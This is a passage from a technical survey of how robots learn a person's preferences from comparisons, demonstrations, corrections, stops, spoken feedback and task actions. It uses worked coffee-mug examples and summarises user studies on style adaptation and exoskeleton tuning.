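The researchers tested this in simulation on the coffee task and on one where an arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. They varied which one or two features the simulated user taught badly, which gave 20 cases. They scored each method by the average true reward of the motions the robot rated highest. On average, the corrected prior beat ordinary information gain by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest gain in a single case was 30.8 percent, after four questions, when the user had badly taught both the distance to the person and the direction of the utensil's point. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading estimates.

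The correction can also do harm when the test wrongly classifies a well-taught feature as poorly taught, because the robot then discards good information and has to ask for it again.

In a test with a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, ten questions were enough to show a difference between the methods. When demonstrations had taught the arm poorly how far to stay from a cat, it passed much closer to the cat after learning with ordinary information gain than with the corrected prior.

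### Telling the user what to look at

Users can also answer better if they know what the robot is trying to learn. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) supports the broader idea of going beyond plain comparisons. It added questions about features to the comparisons. In a lab study of driving style, people preferred the robot that had learned from the richer questions and reported a better experience of training it.

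Merker and colleagues keep the plain comparison but introduce it with an explanation. For example, the robot says that it is uncertain about the distance to the human and asks the user to focus on that. It then assumes that the user ignores everything else. In the user model, each feature gets its own β, which is positive for the features the robot named and zero for the rest:

P(person picks A) ∝ exp(sum over features of β × weight × feature of A)

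The robot learns about the named feature quickly because other differences between the motions do not affect the answer. But it learns nothing about how the user would trade that feature against the others. This matters because the method caps the length of the weight vector at 1. Suppose the robot begins with a weight of 0.8 on distance from the laptop and none on distance from the person. If answers about the person raise the person's weight to 0.9, the laptop's weight must fall to 0.44 or less, although the user has not suggested that the laptop matters less.

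In the simulations, when one feature was poorly taught, explanations combined with the corrected prior helped at first, but the robot's performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. Explanations without the corrected prior eventually made the robot perform worse than it did with no explanations. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instructions as the robot resolves each feature, but have not tested this.

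They did test explanations with 12 people, each of whom taught the coffee task in all four combinations of with and without the corrected prior and with and without explanations. In each combination, participants answered ten questions with the laptop as the poorly taught feature and ten with the person as that feature. Both the corrected prior and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned. Each helped by about the same amount alone, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

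The study was easier for the robot than real use would be. The researchers told it which feature was poorly taught, so it could not pick the wrong one, and a simulated user provided the initial demonstrations. They also told participants what the task required and showed them good examples, so the results measure how well people conveyed a given goal rather than their own preferences. Participants watched simulated motions because some would be unsafe on a real arm. Filtering out the unsafe motions so that people see only acceptable ones would leave the robot with no examples of what people reject.

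Explanations made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. They also lowered the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants did not significantly prefer them, though. The two conditions with explanations had average ranks of 2.08 and 2.17, where 1 is the favourite, and the two without had 2.75 and 3.00. A study of 12 people could easily miss a modest preference, but the comments suggest that participants really did disagree. Some liked knowing what the robot was unsure about, but one was uncertain how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features themselves. These reservations match the problem in the simulations, because a user who considers only the mug's distance from the person cannot show how much closer to the laptop they would let it pass to increase that distance.

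## What do demonstrations and corrections add, and how are the signals combined?

A user who answers comparisons can judge only the motions the robot shows them. They can take hold of the arm to show it a motion it would not have proposed. A demonstration gives the robot a rough idea of the whole task, while a correction shows which part of a motion went wrong. Each needs its own user model, because the person is no longer choosing from a list of options.

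### Working back from a demonstration to a reward

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 method uses feature matching. The robot totals each feature along each demonstration, averages the totals across demonstrations, and looks for a policy whose trajectories have the same averages. Because the return is a weighted sum of these totals, such a policy has the same average return as the demonstrations, whatever the true weights are.

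Suppose the user demonstrates the straight path once and the detour once. The average totals are 0.65 for speed and 0.5 for clearance. The robot can match them by alternating between the two paths, or by always taking a middle path with exactly those totals. Feature matching does not determine which of these is right, or what the weights are. For example, if all the weights were zero, every motion would be equally good, so any demonstration would count as optimal.

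Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, picks the least committal of all the matching distributions over trajectories:

P(trajectory | weights) = exp(weights · features of the trajectory) / (sum of the same expression over all possible trajectories)

This is the noisy-rational model with every possible trajectory as an option and β absorbed into the weights. To fit the weights, the robot repeatedly moves them in the direction of

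average features of the demonstrations − average features that the model predicts

If the current weights make the two paths equally likely and the user demonstrates only the detour, the difference is −0.25 for speed and +0.3 for clearance. The weight on speed therefore falls and the weight on clearance rises. The weights stop changing when the two averages agree.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps a posterior over reward functions instead of a single best fit. In the version that Baur and colleagues use, the person chooses one action at a time:

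P(demonstration | reward function) = product over all steps of exp(β × Q*(s, a)) / (sum over actions b of exp(β × Q*(s, b)))

Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The sum now covers only the actions available at one step, but the robot needs Q* for each candidate reward function, which means solving the task again for each one. A demonstration with 100 steps contributes 100 factors, so the robot can become very confident after a single demonstration, even a poor one.

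### Why demonstrations mislead

People often cannot make a robot arm do what they have in mind. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) notes that remote controls are noisy and often allow fewer independent movements than the arm itself. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* explains that users who guide the arm by hand have to get its whole configuration right at every moment, not just the position of its hand. Even skilled teachers may not demonstrate the behavior they want. Some drivers, for example, wanted an autonomous car to be more timid than they were.

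Palan and colleagues had 15 people use a keyboard to teach a Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its hand low. After learning from five demonstrations per person with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the robot often did not try to reach the goal in a new test scene. In several cases, the learned reward gave too much weight to avoiding collisions. This did no harm in the training scene, but in one test scene the block was closer to the robot, so staying away from it was worth more than reaching the goal. Palan and colleagues expect that more varied training scenes would help, but setting up several physical scenes takes time and money.

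### Corrections as comparisons with the robot's plan

A user who corrects the robot only has to improve on what it was about to do. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* calls this coactive feedback and offers three ways to give it. The user can pick a better trajectory from a ranked list on a touchscreen, move one point of the path by hand while the motors carry the arm's weight, or drag that point on a screen. The robot then makes this update:

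new weights = old weights + features of the improved trajectory − features of the robot's trajectory

Suppose the robot starts with the hurried user's weights, 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on clearance, and proposes the straight path. The careful user replaces it with the detour, which scores 0.5 lower on speed and 0.6 higher on clearance. If the robot adds half of this difference to its weights, they become 0.55 on speed and 0.5 on clearance. The detour now has a return of 0.62 and the straight path 0.595, so the robot will take the detour next time.

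The improved trajectory does not have to be the best one. If the user closes, on average, at least a fraction α of the gap in return between the robot's trajectory and the best one, the robot's average shortfall after T corrections is at most proportional to 1/(α√T). The careful user closes half of the gap to the detour (0.72) by moving the arm from the straight path (0.34) to the middle path (0.53). Someone who closes only a quarter of the gap each time needs four times as many corrections for the same guarantee. A persistent bias in the corrections adds an error that more feedback does not remove.

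The researchers compared this method with one that treated each correction as an optimal demonstration. The second method ranked trajectories much worse on household and grocery tasks because it accumulated contradictory examples. If a user improved the path twice, it treated both of the resulting paths as optimal.

Corrections can also generalize to new objects. The robot stores properties such as "hot", "liquid" and "electronic" for each object, and learns weights for pairs of properties. Correcting the robot when it carries coffee over a laptop therefore also changes how it carries water near a phone. Robots trained on other tasks did better at first on new tasks, but robots without that training eventually caught up.

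Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues (2017) applied the same idea to pushes during a motion. A push lasts only a moment, so the robot first bends its planned trajectory smoothly to follow it. The user model is then

P(corrected trajectory) ∝ exp(weights · (corrected features − planned features) − effort cost × (distance between the trajectories)²)

The last term reflects people's reluctance to push harder than they need to. A small push away from the laptop is evidence that the user wants more clearance, but not that the new distance is ideal. The resulting update has the same form as the coactive one, scaled by the robot's uncertainty about each weight.

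A push usually changes several features at once, which *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues) calls feature coupling. In the example above, the user may have wanted only more clearance, but the detour was also slower, so the robot lowered its weight on speed from 0.8 to 0.55.

### Every signal as a choice

Reward-rational choice, Jeon and colleagues' framework, covers all of these signals. It extends the noisy-rational model to options that are only implied, and to options that stand for several trajectories at once:

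P(choice | reward function) ∝ exp(β × average return of the trajectories that the choice stands for)

| Signal | Assumed set of options | What the choice reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two motions shown | Which motion has the higher return |
| Demonstration | Every motion the person could have shown | The motion is close to the best available |
| Push or edited path | Every possible change to the robot's plan, including none | The changed plan is better than the original |
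| Off switch | Letting the robot continue, or stopping it where it is | Standing still is better than the rest of the motion |
| "Good" or "bad" | The two words | Whether the motion is better or worse than the person expected |
| Sentence | Everything the person might have said | Motions that fit the sentence are better, on average, than those that fit others |

The robot can learn a lot from a single press of the off switch. Suppose standing still has a return of 0, β is 5, and the user presses the switch as the arm starts along the straight path. That path has a return of 0.34 for the careful user and 0.76 for the hurried one, so under this model the press would be a mistake for either. But the careful user would make that mistake 15 percent of the time and the hurried user only 2 percent. A robot that initially considered the two equally likely should now be 88 percent sure the user is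 careful.

The inference goes wrong if the robot assumes the wrong set of alternatives. Suppose the user demonstrates the straight path, again with β = 5. If the alternative was the detour, the robot should assign a probability of 86 percent to the user being in a hurry. But if the joystick was too clumsy for a detour, and the user could only have chosen a similar, slower path with a speed of 0.3 and a clearance of 0.2, the probability should be only 59 percent. If the robot counts motions the person could not produce as alternatives, it mistakes a lack of skill for a preference.

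If the robot leaves out an option the person had, it can reverse its conclusion. Choosing the middle path is evidence of caution if the alternative was the straight path, but of haste if the alternative was the detour. A higher β makes these errors worse because it makes the robot more confident in its wrong conclusion.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Palan and colleagues combine two signals in a method called DemPref. They regard comparisons as more accurate than demonstrations but less informative, so the robot uses demonstrations to find roughly the right region of weights and comparisons to search within it. The posterior from the demonstrations becomes the prior for the comparisons:

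P(weights | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β × sum over demonstrations of weights · features)

This shortcut leaves out the sum over alternative trajectories, so it doesn't account for what else the user could have demonstrated. Even if the mug stayed upright on every possible trajectory, each demonstration would count as evidence that the user cares about keeping it upright.

In simulation, a robot given one demonstration and 10 comparisons learned the reward weights as well as it did from 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in a reaching task. In the reaching task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one. Good demonstrations were harder to produce there, and several poor ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

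DemPref can also keep the demonstration as an option in later questions. The user ranks it against two new motions, and the top-ranked motion is kept for the next round. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. When the demonstration was good, the robot had trouble generating anything better, because volume removal favours motions that differ widely.

In the Fetch study, the same 15 people also taught the robot with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, without this extra step. Significantly more of them thought the DemPref robot did the task better than the one trained on five demonstrations, and significantly more would choose it again. They did not find DemPref easier to use, partly because of the long wait for each comparison. The researchers had told everyone what the task required, so the study tested how well people could convey a given goal.

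### Adding up the losses

Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a neural-network reward model, so nobody has to supply the features. They turn every signal into comparisons. For a demonstration, the robot generates smooth random variations of the person's trajectory and learns to score the original higher. It learns to score a correction above both its variations and the segment of its own motion that the person replaced. Real comparisons need no variations. The total loss is a plain sum:

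total loss = demonstration loss + correction loss + comparison loss

The number of generated comparisons determines how much each signal counts, and Mehta and Losey weight the three signals equally. The method makes the convenient assumption that the person chose the original over the generated variations, but this fails if the person's hand shook and some variations are smoother than the original. Mehta and Losey also acknowledge the problem of a person who cannot reach across the table. That person's demonstrations will all stop short, although they could still recognise a complete motion as better.

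One of their tests closely resembles the mug example. A simulated user taught a simulated arm to carry coffee, either close to the table or without passing over a laptop. With six pieces of feedback, two of each of the three types worked significantly better than six of one type or three each of two types. The results did not differ significantly from those of Jeon and colleagues' method, which had all the relevant features from the start.

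Fifteen people then taught a real arm, five for each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, staying away from the user, and scooping and pouring. Mehta and Losey compared their method with three others that had the same number of inputs. Its final motions were significantly closer to the ideal than those of two of the methods on all three tasks. It beat the third, which copies the person's actions without learning a reward, only on staying away from the user. Participants rated Mehta and Losey's method the best learner but did not find it significantly easier to teach. It also finished in about 10 minutes, while two of the alternatives took more than 15, which may have influenced the ratings.

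The simpler Bayesian method, DemPref, can learn faster when it has all the right features. Mehta and Losey tested it against their network on 500 simulated users, with one demonstration and ten comparisons each. DemPref did better than the network when it had all three features, but when one was missing, it got worse with each further comparison because it attributed every answer to the other two.

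### One posterior with a likelihood for each signal

Baur and colleagues' system, MAVRL, avoids setting a weight for each loss. Each type of feedback gets its own user model, including the ordered logit model for ratings, and all of them depend on one shared reward function. If the signals are independent once that function is fixed, the posterior is

P(reward function | all feedback) ∝ prior × P(demonstrations | reward function) × P(comparisons | reward function) × P(ratings | reward function) × P(stops | reward function)

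Computing this exactly is rarely practical, so a neural network predicts a mean and a variance for the reward of each action in each state. Training adjusts the network to make all the feedback as probable as possible while keeping the rewards near the prior. The noise assumed in each user model now determines how much each signal counts, so the designer still influences the weighting.

The stop model differs from Jeon and colleagues' off switch. It assumes that the user becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes accumulate:

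P(stop now | no stop so far) = 1 − exp(−strictness × accumulated shortfall)

The shortfall of one step is the Q* value of the best action minus that of the action the robot took, and older shortfalls can count for less. Suppose that each step over the laptop has a shortfall of 0.1 for the careful user, the strictness is 1 and older shortfalls count in full. The chance of a stop is then about 10 percent at the first step, 18 percent at the second and 26 percent at the third, so there is a 45 percent chance that the user stops the arm within three steps. The robot can therefore use the timing of the stop to infer which steps were bad. A user might also stop a motion that is better than standing still, because a much better one was available. However, the model doesn't allow for accidental stops, because it gives a stop zero probability if the motion is perfect under some reward function.

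Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL on three small grid worlds and three standard control problems. In the table, a score of 0 matches the performance of a random policy, and 100 matches that of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 41 | 84 | 100 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80 | 95 | 59 | 90 | 100 |
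| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 60 | 46 | 95 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 74 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Balancing a pole | 92 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 94 |

No single signal was best everywhere, and the signals failed in different ways. Rewards learned from demonstrations were reliable along the demonstrated path but uncertain elsewhere. Those learned from comparisons covered a wider area but were sometimes high in places that trajectories merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal, and stops identified the areas to avoid.

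The combined version in the last column has an advantage because it received all the feedback that the other four received separately. When the researchers held the total amount of feedback fixed, combinations matched or beat the best single signal on the control problems. On the grids, getting all the feedback from one informative signal was often better than dividing it among all the signals.

Combining signals also protected the robot against some wrong assumptions about users. On two of the grids, the researchers made the robot's assumptions about comparisons, ratings, stops or demonstrations wrong, one at a time. The combined version kept at least 90 percent of its performance when the wrong assumption was about comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38 to 50 percent when it was about demonstrations. All the feedback was simulated, so the tests do not show how the system would handle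 people's habits and inconsistencies.

### Explaining a correction in words

Words can separate the features that a push mixes together. In QuickLAP, the user pushes the robot and speaks at the same time. A language model first picks out the features that the sentence is about. A second call to a language model then proposes a change to each of their weights, along with its confidence. The robot holds the other weights nearly fixed and combines the two sources of evidence:

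change in weight = (v × change in feature + change proposed from the words) / (v / p + 1)

Here v is the variance of the uncertainty about the words, and p is the variance of the prior uncertainty about the weight. Suppose p and v are both 0.5, and the careful user pushes the arm onto the detour and says "keep away from the laptop". The push alone would raise the weight on clearance by 0.3. If the language model outputs 0.8, the combined change is 0.55, which raises the weight on clearance from 0.2 to 0.75. The weight on speed stays close to 0.8 because the user didn't mention it. The robot takes the detour without inferring that the user has stopped caring about speed.

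Abi Nader and colleagues first tested this with a simulated arm and simulated users. The error in the learned weights was 0.044 with pushes and words, 0.043 with words alone, and 0.102 with pushes alone. The version that learned from words alone still gave the language model a description of the push, which helped it interpret the sentence. In a pilot with 12 expert users and a real arm, both versions with language again did better than pushes alone.

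The combination mattered more for ordinary users. Fifteen people saw how a simulated car should drive, then corrected it with a steering wheel and their voice. The error was 0.46 with both signals, 0.57 with words alone and 0.58 with the wheel alone, and participants preferred the combined version. They found it significantly more understandable and collaborative than the wheel alone, but not significantly easier to use. People often said things like "move to the right lane", which did not match any of the robot's features, and the physical correction then had more influence. One person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and the words kept the robot from learning the opposite of what the person meant.

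Processing each correction took roughly three to six seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second would travel at least 1.4 metres in that time, so the mug would probably have passed the laptop before the robot learned from the correction. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that smaller models could cut the delay to less than a second.

Users can also correct the robot with words instead of a push. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) show the user one motion and ask how to improve it, for instance "move farther from the stove". Beforehand, they train neural networks to represent motions and phrases as vectors in the same space, so that adding the vector for "faster" to a motion's vector gives the vector of a faster motion. The reward model then learns to score the improved motion higher than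 the original, and higher than the motions that other phrases would have produced. The second comparison uses the implied choice set, since a user who mentions the stove could have mentioned the speed instead.

Ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon near a pan, giving 20 comparisons in one session and 20 phrases in another. Over the course of the session, they rated the motions learned from language significantly higher than those learned from comparisons. Giving language feedback took 11 percent less time on average, even with typing, because they watched one motion instead of two. However, eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, while six found language convenient. The same people had already used language feedback in an earlier study, which may have given language an advantage.

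In a further study with ten people, choosing the motions by information gain did not significantly improve the ratings. The system also has to learn its vocabulary beforehand from labeled pairs of motions, and each label describes one feature. It cannot directly interpret "be careful around that stove", which is closer to how people talk.

### Learning from what the person does

A person working alongside a robot may be too busy to teach it. Some researchers look for unintended signals in people's gaze or facial expressions. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the person's actions in the task. In the experiment, a robot arm passes ingredients to someone making a pizza. If the person waits for the cheese before adding the sauce, the robot can infer that they want the cheese first and hand it over sooner next time.

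The robot assumes that the same weights describe how the person wants to work and how they want the robot to work. It treats each of the person's actions as a noisy-rational choice among everything they could have done at that moment. The person can also press a button to approve or reject the robot's actions. A rejection implies only that some other action available to the robot would have been better, so it is weak evidence when the robot had many alternatives.

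In simulation, the error in the learned weights after ten pizzas was 0.15 with both signals, 0.24 with actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. The researchers then had 21 people make three pizzas each with a real arm, and estimated their preferences afterwards from the recordings:

| Signal | Error in the weights | Robot actions that conflicted with the person's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 1.005 | 47% |
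| The person's actions | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

The differences in error were not statistically significant overall (p = 0.07), and the robot's behaviour conflicted least with people's preferences when it ignored the buttons. The clearest practical benefit is that the robot gets some evidence from people who rarely press a button.

The assumption of shared weights suits pizza-making, where both partners have to add ingredients in the same order. It is riskier for the mug task, because a user who carries their own coffee over the laptop may trust their own hands more than the robot's and still want the arm to go around it.

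## How can one task be fitted to one person's style?

The hurried user and the careful user both want a full mug of coffee and differ only in how they want it delivered. A robot could learn once how to deliver a mug, then learn only the preferred style from each person. This takes less feedback than teaching the whole task again, but it works only if changing the style doesn't change the goal.

### Holding the goal fixed

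A style preference ranks the motions that reach the goal. One simple way to build this into the reward function is to add a bonus for success:

return = bonus × (1 if the mug arrives full, otherwise 0) + weights · features

If the weights add up to 1 and each feature runs from 0 to 1, the style part of the return lies between 0 and 1. Any success bonus above 1 then makes every successful motion better than every failed one. Without the bonus, a user who cared only about clearance would again seem to want the mug held in a far corner.

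When a motion's outcome is uncertain, a robot may still trade success for style. Suppose the bonus for success is 2. One motion succeeds 90 percent of the time and has a style score of 0.2, while another succeeds 70 percent of the time and has a style score of 0.8. Their expected returns are 2.0 and 2.2, so the robot picks the less reliable motion. It would pick the more reliable one only if the bonus were above 3.

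In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) found that how often a simulated robot found an object in a house varied with its style. They assumed that every user wanted the robot to find the object, and varied the weights on five other objectives, including speed, exploration and safety. With equal weights, the robot succeeded in 60 percent of searches. Extra weight on exploring the house raised this to 68 percent, and extra weight on safety lowered it to 50 percent. The safer robot avoided narrow places, so it probably saw less of each house.

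### Four ways to adapt to a new person

The main designs differ in how much of the work the robot can do before it meets the user.

| Design | What the robot learns once | What it learns for each person |
|---|---|---|
| New weights on shared features | How to measure the features | One weight per feature |
| A policy that takes the weights as an input | How to act well under any weights | One weight per feature |
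| A reward model that scores named qualities | What each quality looks like, and how to produce more or less of it | A target score for each quality |
| Fine-tuning on examples | The task in general | The style itself, stored in the policy's network |

Most of the methods in earlier sections follow the first design, which can need as few as ten comparisons per user when there are only a handful of features. Dennler and colleagues, in their study of handovers and gestures, started each task with no assumptions about the participant's preferences, so answers from earlier tasks didn't help with later ones. The robot must also find a new motion whenever the weights change. An arm with a good planner can do this quickly, but a policy trained by trial and error may need long retraining for every user.

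The second design avoids the retraining. At the start of each training episode, Hwang and colleagues drew random weights, gave them to the policy as an extra input and used them to calculate its reward. After 130 million steps in 10,000 simulated houses, the policy could respond to weights it had never received. For a household with a sleeping child, the user might put 0.7 on safety, 0.3 on exploration and nothing on speed.

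The robot then has to estimate at most five numbers per person. Hwang and colleagues tested several kinds of feedback on five scenarios for which experts had chosen the weights. In the table, a similarity of 1 means the estimated weights had the same proportions as the experts'. For the last column, people read a scenario, watched two motions and picked the one that better suited the scenario, so guessing would give 50 percent.

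| Feedback | Amount | Similarity to the experts' weights | People picked the intended motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Comparisons of two trajectories | 50 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Comparisons of two groups, with two trajectories in each | 25 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Written instruction, which ChatGPT turned into weights | 1 | 0.61 | 60% |

Both trajectories in a group came from the same weights, which made the difference between the groups easier to see. The user watched 100 trajectories with either kind of comparison, but the robot learned far more from the groups. It needed 500 ordinary comparisons to reach a similarity of 0.90. But even with the best estimates, people picked the intended motion only 15 percentage points more often than chance. Perhaps the policy changed its behaviour too subtly, or the experts' weights poorly described what people wanted in those scenarios.

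*PCHC* (2026) applies the same design to a humanoid that walks and gets up after falling. Its single policy performed about as well as separate policies that were each trained for one fixed preference. *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) makes similarity to human demonstrations one of the adjustable objectives, so a user can decide after training how closely the robot should imitate them.

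### Scoring named qualities separately

The second design still needs someone to define the objectives in advance, but in the third, annotators name the qualities themselves. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) were concerned that there is often no clear answer to which of two attempts is better overall. In one task, a robot arm moves toast from a tray to a plate. One attempt might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, and another might use the spatula but drop the toast. The annotators therefore watched both videos and said which was better for hygiene, which was better for speed, and so on.

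A single reward model learns from all these answers. Its inputs are the video and the name of a quality, and it is trained with the Bradley-Terry model on each quality separately. Because it processes the names as language, it can transfer what it learns about "speed" to "fast". It then scores every recorded motion on each quality, and the researchers rescale the scores so that each quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The policy learns to reproduce each recorded motion given that motion's scores. The user can then request a style by entering different scores, which for the mug might be "speed: −0.5, distance from the laptop: 2".

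On four tasks with a real arm, this method averaged 75 percent success, compared with 37 percent for the next best method. A policy trained the same way on a similar number of overall choices reached 34 percent. Each task used between 239 and 325 pairs of videos. For the toast, annotators used 41 different names for qualities and gave nearly 1,500 judgments on 295 pairs. Each judgment took a little over half as long as an overall choice, because annotators could give several after watching one pair.

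The policy could also combine qualities in ways its demonstrations did not. In a simulated task, the demonstrations showed a nut being placed on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When the researchers asked for the right peg and high speed, the policy finished in about 253 time steps, compared with 348 for a policy that imitated the demonstrations.

A new user doesn't have to compare any videos, because the few hundred pairs only have to be compared once for each task. However, the user does have to choose suitable target scores, a step that has not been automated. The robot will also misinterpret a user who means something different by "careful" than the annotators did. Torne and colleagues tested adjustment mainly by changing the target peg or bowl, not with people who wanted different styles, so their experiments don't show how serious this problem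 is.

The fourth design, fine-tuning, trains an existing policy further on examples in the wanted style. It can teach a style that nobody has expressed as a feature or a score, but it needs many examples. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides over 100 trajectories on average for each combination of task, scene and preference. Software generated most of this data, and few users would want to demonstrate a task 100 times themselves.

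### The same person in a different context

Fixed weights cannot describe a user who worries about the laptop only when there is coffee in the mug. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue in *Context Matters* that such a user's priorities stay the same while the context changes how much a feature matters. They replace each feature with a calibrated one that depends on both the original feature and the rest of the state, then apply the user's weights to the calibrated features.

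In their system, a neural network learns the calibrated feature. A simple formula is enough to show the effect:

calibrated clearance = 1 − fullness × (1 − clearance)

With an empty mug, every path has a calibrated clearance of 1, because there is nothing to spill. With a full mug, calibrated clearance equals ordinary clearance. The careful user's weights remain 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on clearance throughout:

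| Mug | Calibrated clearance, straight path | Calibrated clearance, detour | Return, straight path | Return, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Half full | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Full | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

The robot should take the straight path when the mug is empty and the detour once the mug is more than about a fifth full. For the hurried user, it should take the straight path every time.

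To teach a calibrated feature, the user compares two states and says in which one the robot better respects a particular feature. For example, the robot respects "distance from the laptop" better with an empty mug close to the laptop than with a full one in the same place. The user can also say that the two states are equivalent, which shows the robot where the context makes no difference.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues first tested this with simulated users, asking 100 such questions per feature. The robot could then learn a new user's weights from 5 to 10 ordinary comparisons. With so few comparisons, its rewards were up to 15 percent more accurate than those of a method that learned a shared representation from many tasks. That method needed about ten times as many comparisons to match that accuracy. However, the calibrated features did not fully capture that distance from the laptop is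 irrelevant when the mug is empty, because randomly chosen questions can miss important combinations of states.

The approach saves the most feedback if context affects everyone in the same way, because the robot then learns the calibrated features only once. A study with 12 people casts doubt on whether it does. Each person taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how the stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. For distance from a person, six people wanted roughly the same pattern, and the other six wanted five different variations. For the stove, seven agreed, and the other five each wanted something different. The robot may therefore have to learn some calibrated features separately for each person. Participants' ratings of how well the robot had captured their preferences levelled off between 50 and 100 questions per feature,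 many more than the 5 to 10 comparisons needed for the weights.

Words may be an easier way to convey context. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues use a vision-language model to help interpret a person's stated preferences in the context of their surroundings. They apply the result to a navigation policy with adjustable objectives.

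### Fitting an exoskeleton to its wearer

Differences between people are especially clear when the robot moves the user's own body. The Atalante exoskeleton walks for its wearer, and its designers have no formula for comfort. They cannot use energy consumption as a substitute because walking in the device takes the wearer no effort. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) instead had wearers compare gaits and suggest improvements.

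That method could handle only one or two gait settings at a time because it kept an estimate for every possible combination. Six settings with ten values each would give a million gaits. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) made the search manageable by considering only a small part of this space at a time. In each round, the algorithm draws a random line through the best gait found so far. It then picks a promising gait, either on the line or from those it already has feedback about, and the wearer compares it with the previous one. In simulation, the algorithm found good gaits within about 20 rounds when users also suggested changes.

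Six able-bodied people then used it to tune settings such as step length, step width and pelvis tilt. Most people's choices fitted a measure of dynamic stability, in which the walker's movement helps prevent a fall. One person's choices fitted static stability, in which the walker could stop at any moment and remain standing. An exoskeleton tuned to the majority would have given this person a gait that didn't match their choices.

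Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, worked with a device that assists the wearer's own walking, so energy use did matter. Three people each tried 24 settings for three minutes apiece, rating their comfort from 1 to 5 while the researchers measured their breathing to estimate energy use. The method keeps comfort and energy use as separate scores and looks for the Pareto set, which contains every setting that no other setting beats on both. The wearer can then choose from this set as circumstances change, for example when they are late for a meeting.

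The three people's Pareto sets barely overlapped. One person was most comfortable with the exoskeleton switched off, but used the least energy when its help with lifting the leg was close to the maximum. When the researchers tested the method on new settings, it predicted 17 of 18 orderings correctly, so the differences between people were probably more than noise.

The two newcomers to the device found weak assistance most comfortable, while the experienced wearer found strong assistance both comfortable and efficient. Three people are too few to show that experience caused the difference. If it did, a newcomer's answers would become outdated as the person got used to the device, and the person would have to repeat the session, which lasted three to four hours in this study. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) describes a hip exoskeleton meant to be fitted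 faster, which updates its estimate of the wearer's reward function and adjusts its assistance in real time.

### People who want a robot to move differently from them

Demonstrations can teach a robot the wrong style, because people don't always want it to act as they do. The drivers in the study that Bıyık cites wanted a car more timid than themselves, so even a perfect copy of their own driving would not have suited them. Comparisons avoid this problem because people judge the car's driving, not their own.

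Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a robot arm in *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration* (2026). In the main study, 20 people demonstrated household tasks such as putting dishes in a dishwasher, then explored different versions of the motion until the robot had estimated what they preferred. Participants wanted much smoother motions than they had demonstrated, perhaps partly because smooth motions are hard to demonstrate.

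The study also tested whether the robot could reuse a person's preferences from one task in another, which would make new tasks easier to teach. But people's preferences for loading a dish differed from their preferences for closing the dishwasher, particularly in smoothness. Preferences also differed between people. If this holds more widely, a robot cannot learn a single set of weights for each person and has to learn their style separately for each task. A general liking for smooth motion could still serve as a starting point. The researchers tested only short tasks with one kind of robot, and other aspects of style may carry over better.

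### Asking for a style in words

A user could avoid most of this teaching if the robot already understood instructions such as "keep away from the stove". Vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and written instructions directly into robot actions, seem well suited to this. LIBERO-PeRM tests them in simulation on 37 preferences of three types:

- Motion preferences concern the path, such as moving slowly or staying away from an object.
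- Skill preferences concern how the robot performs a step, such as picking up a mug by its handle.
- User profiles guide the choice of objects or places, such as choosing dairy products or putting kitchenware in the middle drawer.

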